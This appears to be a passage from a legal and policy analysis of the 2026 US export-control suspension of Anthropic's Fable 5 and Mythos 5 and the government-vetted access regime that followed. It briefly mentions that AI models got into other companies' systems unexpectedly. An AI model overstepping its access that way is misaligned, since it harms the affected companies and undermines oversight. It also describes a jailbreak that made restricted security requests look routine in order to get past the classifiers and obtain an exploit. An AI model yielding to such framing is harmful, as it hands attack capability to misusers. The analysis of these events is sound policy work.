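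On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees from the restrictions, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An engineer's access to Mythos 5 then depended on whether her employer was on the approved list, rather than on her nationality. All the approved organisations were American, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

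Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The export order may not have been the cause, because an older dispute over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was still going on.

Foreign governments noticed how little say they had. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Shivaram reports in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on particular models.

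### The dispute over the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do some security work that its classifiers should have blocked, by making the request look more routine. The model found several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Nobody disputes these facts, but the two sides disagree about how much they mattered.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, the administration "reluctantly" issued the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5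 jailbreak*. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein.

An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had paused access or started working on a fix.

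The government did not publish its evidence, which leaves a large gap in its account. Sacks had also clashed repeatedly with Anthropic in the past. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call from Amazon. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

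According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account is secondhand, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. Even so, the assessment is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the model as an emergency.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It repeated Amazon's examples on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. For the single exploit, Anthropic tried eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

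These tests are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have done by using the same trick on harder targets, which is what a security official would want to know. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, when it had an obvious commercial interest in the result.

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme, read Amazon's findings. She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need an AI model to do, and that any fix would make it less useful to them. Anthropic had given her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An administration source called her a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut her analysis.

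Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter after the shutdown. He had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said Amazon's findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Many signatories worked for companies that need such tools, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew from experience what other models could do.

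A minority thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity. The open letter insisted that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, as Kahn later reported, while Anthropic was still claiming that Mythos 5 did this more effectively than any other model. These claims about Mythos 5 contradict each other, though both sides can be right about the jailbreak, which did not reach the abilities that make the model unusual.

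On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity. Its case for its own conduct on 12 June is weaker. Officials were asking for a pause while people investigated a report from a company that knew the model well, and a voluntary pause of a few days might have spared users the eighteen-day suspension. But the government had not shown Anthropic anything that justified a pause, and 90 minutes is not enough time to investigate a report. Amodei had also argued days earlier that governments should have the power to block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions, but the government used that power without the protection.

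### The price of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's measurement, it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99 percent block rate protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic would probably notice an account that triggered the classifier 99 times. The block rate therefore matters mainly in combination with monitoring, which was already part of Fable 5's design before the suspension.

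The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would have this kind of drawback. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders cannot tell how much it inconvenienced programmers.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it, the user may get much the same answer. The repair makes sense as a way to limit access to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, but it probably did little to reduce the specific risk that Amazon had reported.

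Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He wrote in a letter to Anthropic that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (described in Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export of the two models, including deemed exports (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

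Anthropic set out its own commitments in more detail:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model before a broad release, with Anthropic's staff on hand to help.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
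- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic had already worked with the US government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and officials knew about Fable 5 before it came out. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had notified them several times and they had not objected. Earlier government access might therefore not have prevented the June suspension, since another company raised the alarm two days after the release. The commitment to share jailbreaks quickly is more relevant, as is the common scale for rating their severity that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

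Subscribers got Fable 5 back without a nationality check. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

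## Whether using a hosted model is an export

Kessler assumed that BIS has the power to stop people from using a model. This is doubtful, because export law applies only to exports, and people who used Fable 5 received nothing from Anthropic except the model's answers. BIS had told companies for years that using software on someone else's computer was not an export. Lutnick treated it as one, and no court has ruled on whether he had the authority to.

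### Lutnick's two authorities

Lutnick's letter cited one statute and one regulation, § 744.22(b), which dates from a January 2021 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with a military-intelligence organisation in certain countries. BIS's current text, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries under US embargoes or terrorism designations, such as Iran and North Korea.

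Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown thinks this fear has a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. The order's scope is harder to justify, because Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including Canadian civilians.

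The government could answer that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account from an address in Germany or borrow someone's login. The regulation does cover diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable customer and then on to someone else. But if the chance of diversion is enough to justify a ban on all foreigners, the list of countries has no purpose. The argument is also weak for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

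Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), according to the text on FindLaw, the Commerce Secretary can impose interim controls on emerging technology, for example by informing a person that they need an export licence. An "is informed" letter is therefore an acceptable method, and the power isn't limited to a list of countries. But it applies only to technology that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. Officials must consider what other countries are developing, how a control would affect American work on the technology and whether it would stop the technology from spreading. They must also allow a period for public comment.

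The government announced no such process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the order came only three days after their release. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cites the wrong paragraph of the statute, but the statute does contain the requirement. S&P Global reports that Kessler was comparing the order with a licence application when he said it needed no interagency review, but § 4817 has its own interagency process.

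The government might point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on artificial intelligence as a possible emerging technology in November 2018. It would then have to persuade a court that a general request for comments, made three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, was enough to identify these models. BIS also normally assesses whether a technology is available abroad, according to its *Emerging Technology Division*. Anthropic raised this point when it found that a Chinese model could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

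### Weights, answers and remote use

Under either authority, the government also has to show that Anthropic exported something. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the acts that needed a licence included taking the models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Typing a question to a hosted model on a website is not obviously any of these.

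Mayer Brown believes that, if the models themselves are the controlled item, this is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that other item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI models then. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

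Export law applies most clearly to the weights. Sending them to a foreign company would be an export in the ordinary sense, and letting a foreign employee in California open the file is probably a deemed export. BIS classed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. This seems better than classing them as object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes, because the weights contain nearly everything the developer learned from training. The argument for object code is that machines run weights and people can't read them.

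However, a control on the weights would have done little about the jailbreak, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers and every customer could still have used the model through them.

The argument for controlling answers is that one containing information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool may itself meet the definition of technology, and Anthropic clearly releases it to the person who asked. This argument covers only some answers, which might include a working exploit. It would not cover a cake recipe, and probably would not cover an answer that only repeats published information. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers, and that an answer the model hasn't written yet is at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

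To justify banning the whole model because of some dangerous answers, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Most users lost the models because Lutnick treated access as an export. But a programmer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check some code gets only an answer and learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

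For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "released" the model to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that briefly seeing an item may not be enough. Using Fable 5 reveals less about the model than visiting a factory reveals about its machines.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive and notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Loveless argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should allow in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why access counts as an export, because the intangible technology that BIS has traditionally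 controlled is something the recipient learns or keeps.

The exception for published software further complicates the government's case. The export regulations do not cover software that its owner has already made widely available to the public, a rule that partly reflects the same free-speech concerns as the *Bernstein* and *Junger* cases. If opening Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June counted as releasing the model, Anthropic could claim to have published it. The Harvard Law Review calls this exception a "plausible out", but it is probably a weak one, because Anthropic never gave the public a copy of the software or permission to pass it on, and it offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners. However, if the model was not published because users received no copy, it is hard to see how Anthropic exported it to them.

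### Distillation

Commerce did not explain its reasoning, but the Harvard Law Review expected it to argue that access is equivalent to release because users can make something close to a copy of the model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without containing its weights. A laboratory that wanted Fable 5's skill at debugging could send it hundreds of thousands of faulty programs and train a model on the corrections. The laboratory would hold the new model's weights, so an order to Anthropic could not switch that model off.

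Anthropic would find it hard to deny the danger in court, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a release, just as the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make handing over object code a release. BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule even though a programmer can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code.

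The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier and doesn't require recovering the original. But distillation usually takes a great many requests, and Anthropic can look for them. The argument might support limiting bulk use or banning particular laboratories, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks a few questions a day.

### The control list and sanctions law

BIS could have written a control-list entry for advanced models instead of sending a letter. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a holding category in which BIS could publish the technical features that worry it. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was covered. This would be fairer, but BIS would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export, because a list entry determines which items need a licence for export, not what counts as one.

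Sanctions law is less tied to exports. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on information technology mainly concerns imports and foreign adversaries, so it would be an odd basis for blocking Canadians' access to an American product.

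The exemption for informational materials may also matter for the June letter, because § 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary to use the emerging-technology power on technology that the exemption covers. The Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of this power. If Fable 5's answers are informational materials, the power might not apply to them even if they are also technology.

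### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Its supporters were mainly worried that Chinese companies that can't import advanced American chips can rent time on them in another country's data centre. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

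The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access over a network to an item that is under US export jurisdiction and physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds remote access throughout the 2018 Act, including to the clause that lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence.

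One supporter told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text in the Congressional Record applies to any foreign person. The supporter cited access to tools for offensive cyber operations as an example of what the bill would cover. If the bill became law, an order as broad as the one in June would have a much firmer legal basis. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

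The House vote is good evidence, though not proof, against Lutnick's reading. Legislators seldom give an agency a power they think it already has, but Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, and only one chamber has voted on this bill. In August 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. A Senate version by David McCormick went to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

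### Legion's lawsuit

While Anthropic negotiated with the government, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is a start-up whose software helps to draft and manage legal cases. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

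Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 export-control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, and that no current export classification covered access to hosted models. The classification argument would not have been enough to win, because BIS can require a licence by letter for items not on the control list.

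Legion employed developers who worked remotely from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and this strengthened its case because the order applied directly to them. If all its staff had been American, the government could have said that Legion lost access only because Anthropic was unable to sort its users. Legion's case was still difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted entirely outside his powers or violated the Constitution.

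Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no judge ruled on its claims. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped them.

Federal courts decide live disputes, so a judge has little reason to block an order that has been withdrawn. But a defendant who stops doing something after a lawsuit begins normally has to show that it won't start again, and courts can hear a dispute that is likely to recur but always ends too soon for a ruling. Almost no lawsuit could be decided in eighteen days, and Lutnick had said he could reimpose the controls. When he withdrew them, he cited the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that he had lacked the authority to impose them.

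Legion could therefore have tried to continue its case. The government would have replied that Anthropic had since improved its safeguards and that any future order would rest on different facts. Legion's case can no longer settle the legal questions, which remain open. Companies that voluntarily drop a case can usually sue again, but Legion has little reason to pay for a lawsuit while it can use the model.

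Two rulings in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon suggest the outcome would have been hard to predict. In August a California judge found that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism rather than because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security grounds for excluding Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Washington judges might also have deferred to Lutnick on how dangerous Fable 5 was, but they would have had less reason to defer on whether remote use is an export, which is a question about what a statute means.

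### The next vetted programme

A BIS letter can cut off access to a model even if BIS is wrong about the law. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic shut the models down within hours. According to News Times, the company had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier, which made a fight with the government especially risky. Most companies would probably also obey first and argue afterwards. Legion took eleven days to file its complaint, so vetted users who need a model within a week can't count on a court to restore it in time.

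If access is an export, customers may also have to comply with export rules. A bank that connects Mythos 5 to its own security tools might be exporting the model whenever a foreign contractor uses those tools, even if he never logs in to Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace these indirect connections, including automated agents and coding tools that pass requests to a restricted model.

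A developer planning a vetted programme can't be sure which members the government may legally cut off. If Lutnick's reading was right, BIS can exclude any foreign partner from a hosted model within hours, however carefully the developer vetted them, but it has no such power if it can control only the weights. Until a court or Congress settles the question, developers have to plan for Lutnick's reading, and foreign partners have the least secure access.

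Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process for any licensing of advanced models. The four House members sought similar clarity about the June order, asking Lutnick what would persuade the department to lift it, how long that would take and who would decide. The regulation he cited contains no criteria for lifting an order.

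## Government-approved access to frontier models, June to December 2026

The administration also had a less forceful way than Lutnick's letter to influence who could use a new model. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show officials their most powerful models before release and to choose the first users together with the government. Developers can decline, but few would have wanted to after what happened to Anthropic.

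### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA designates these models after consulting other officials, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask in advance whether a model it is building will qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

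Trusted partners, like the public, get access only after the 30 days. A company that maintains widely used software could therefore wait up to a month longer for a tool that finds flaws in its code. The wait may be worthwhile if officials discover a weakness in the safeguards. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments and can use unrepaired flaws to do so. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the models but does not specify them.

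The order also sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does, no criteria for choosing those partners, and no procedure for a company that officials reject. It does not specify what happens if officials find a serious problem on the twenty-ninth day. A standard closing clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

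The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing. Officials can't cite that section as authority to require a licence, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore require a licence ten days later under export law without contradicting the order.

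Part of the order was meant to help defenders outside Project Glasswing. It told the Department of Homeland Security to make cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. However, the order relied on agencies' existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds it unclear how they would pay for the new services. The same analysis warns that voluntary review will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

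### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request and quoted a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". When the model launched, Altman posted that it was in limited preview "at the request of the US government" and that OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank). According to Quartz (2026), the government had vetted the partners who could use the model during the preview.

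On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, not much less than the 18 it spent without Fable 5. But the delayed release of GPT-5.6 did less damage than the suspension of Fable 5, because nobody lost access they already had. Legion told a court just two weeks after Fable 5 came out that the model was integral to its business, whereas few companies can have depended on GPT-5.6 when the government limited it.

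The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that companies take part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest models, a decision that developers had previously made themselves.

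The official's statement may be literally true, since the government asked and OpenAI agreed. But Anthropic had refused a similar request on 12 June and received a binding order within hours. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI noticed. That was probably not OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. Still, Altman made clear publicly that he would rather have launched the model openly, and OpenAI did not do so until officials agreed.

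The think tank calls the result the equivalent of a licensing regime. It may be worse for developers in one respect. A company applying to BIS for an export licence can look up which rules apply and the bureau's policy for judging applications. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and its customers could not know when the preview would end. However, the informal process took less than two weeks, which is faster than many licensing systems.

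### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework that the order required. They had finished it by 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, they discussed it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini, who reported on the meeting for Fortune, wrote that it was unclear whether the text was final. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework had been finalised in August but was still unpublished.

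The order requires the cyber test, but not the framework, to be classified. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might describe useful attacks. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner or how long a review lasts.

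Axios' *Scoop* reported some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged developers to submit models close to their final form. This makes sense because safeguards can change late in development, but a developer will learn of any objection when it is nearly ready to launch.

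The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order itself makes no distinction between open and closed models. The framework also expressly avoids restricting open models after release, which is realistic, as Meta learned when LLaMA's weights leaked. Leaving them out of the review before release is harder to defend. If officials find a problem in a hosted model after release, the developer can still fix it or switch the model off, but for an open model the review before release is the last chance to act.

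Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy might also deter firms that had not been at the meeting, because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Meanwhile, officials told the invited companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

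The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was more open than the 2026 framework. The NSA's terms were public, and an author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee. The 2026 framework may have similar protections, but a company outside the process can't check.

### Vetted programmes after July

In mid-July the administration launched "Gold Eagle", the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had called for by 2 July. Under the order, it is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and organise repairs. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the clearinghouse would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. Another part of the order lets officials and developers choose partners together, but the order does not give the clearinghouse this role or let the government choose alone. CNBC concluded that the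 future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt.

Daybreak lasted at least through the summer. OpenAI was still reorganising the programme's tiers in August and tightening its login rules in September, so it was probably not about to close it. OpenAI therefore still ran the checks on its users. It is less clear how much the government influenced the choice of members for the most powerful models.

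Companies wanted to join the government's list of trusted partners but had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reported that outsiders did not know how the programme worked. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also described the list as unknown to the public and much of the industry. Earlier vetted tiers were sometimes strict or badly designed, but applicants knew where to apply. A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax can read the Select Agent rules, and a geneticist who wants patients' records can read dbGaP's.

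An unpublished list also makes a suspension harder to plan for, because a bank that doesn't know why it qualified can't tell what would get it removed. Lutnick's annex of 26 June at least named the more than 100 approved institutions, though he could change the names at any time.

Partners abroad were in a weaker position. On 1 July Anthropic was still consulting the government about restoring their access to Mythos 5, although the law no longer required it to. In August Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework. That question probably mattered especially to ENISA, the EU agency that had lost its promised access to Mythos in June.

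After the US midterm elections in November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Australia to get priority access to the most capable American AI tools, according to *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, an Australian newspaper report republished in altered form by the aggregator Head Topics. She said the US government should not have withheld Mythos from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. According to the article, the ban had covered Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States, and the government "partly wound back" the restrictions after a couple of months.

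The article's account doesn't fit Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which lifted the controls completely after eighteen days. The article may have the dates wrong, or it may be counting the extra time that foreign partners spent waiting for Anthropic and the government to agree. It is too imprecise to show which agencies had Mythos 5 by the end of the year, but it describes access to Mythos as still heavily restricted, mostly to financial institutions, large technology companies and cloud providers. A rural hospital would not be in any of these groups, despite the order's good intentions.

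David Wroe, who works on AI security at Good Ancestors, told the newspaper that the United States should build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries, and that Australia would benefit. Anthropic was considering Australia as a site for data centres to train its models. Local data centres could bring jobs and expertise, but they wouldn't protect Australian users from another order like the one in June, which bound Anthropic wherever its servers were.

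By December, the administration's talks with developers had moved on to safety controls. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed its AI accord, a set of voluntary commitments on these controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The problem was urgent because OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had then admitted to three similar incidents. The published commitments did not cover what happens to a trusted partner if the government suspends a model.

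### The November rule on remote access to chips

In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips. It took effect on the 19th and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Remote access was also the issue that had made the June order legally doubtful, but the new rule does little to settle the question for models.

The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting computing power in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters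 or those of its ultimate parent are in China, so the rule covers a Chinese company's French subsidiary but not a Chinese engineer at a French company.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of trillions of operations that a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for AI, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

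989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The number is small for this industry. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could have exported a low-volume order with more than twice this computing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

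Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That is 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the customer then rents 300 more, the total rises to about 12.6 million and the operator needs permission from BIS, which treats the change of use as a new transfer even though no chip has moved. Putting the extra 300 chips in another building wouldn't avoid this, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

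Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre can't or won't say, exporters must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to the National Law Review (2026). BIS exempted computing that companies use only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, provided the arrangement is reported. It also abolished the validated end-user programme's special approval scheme for trusted data centres, but the general programme continues.

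The legal basis is disputed here as well. WilmerHale notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that export rules did not cover cloud computing services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but Congress had still not passed the bill in November. BIS now claims much of that power without the bill. It maintains that an older rule already required a licence in some cases where a single restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it suggests that companies in this position report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable.

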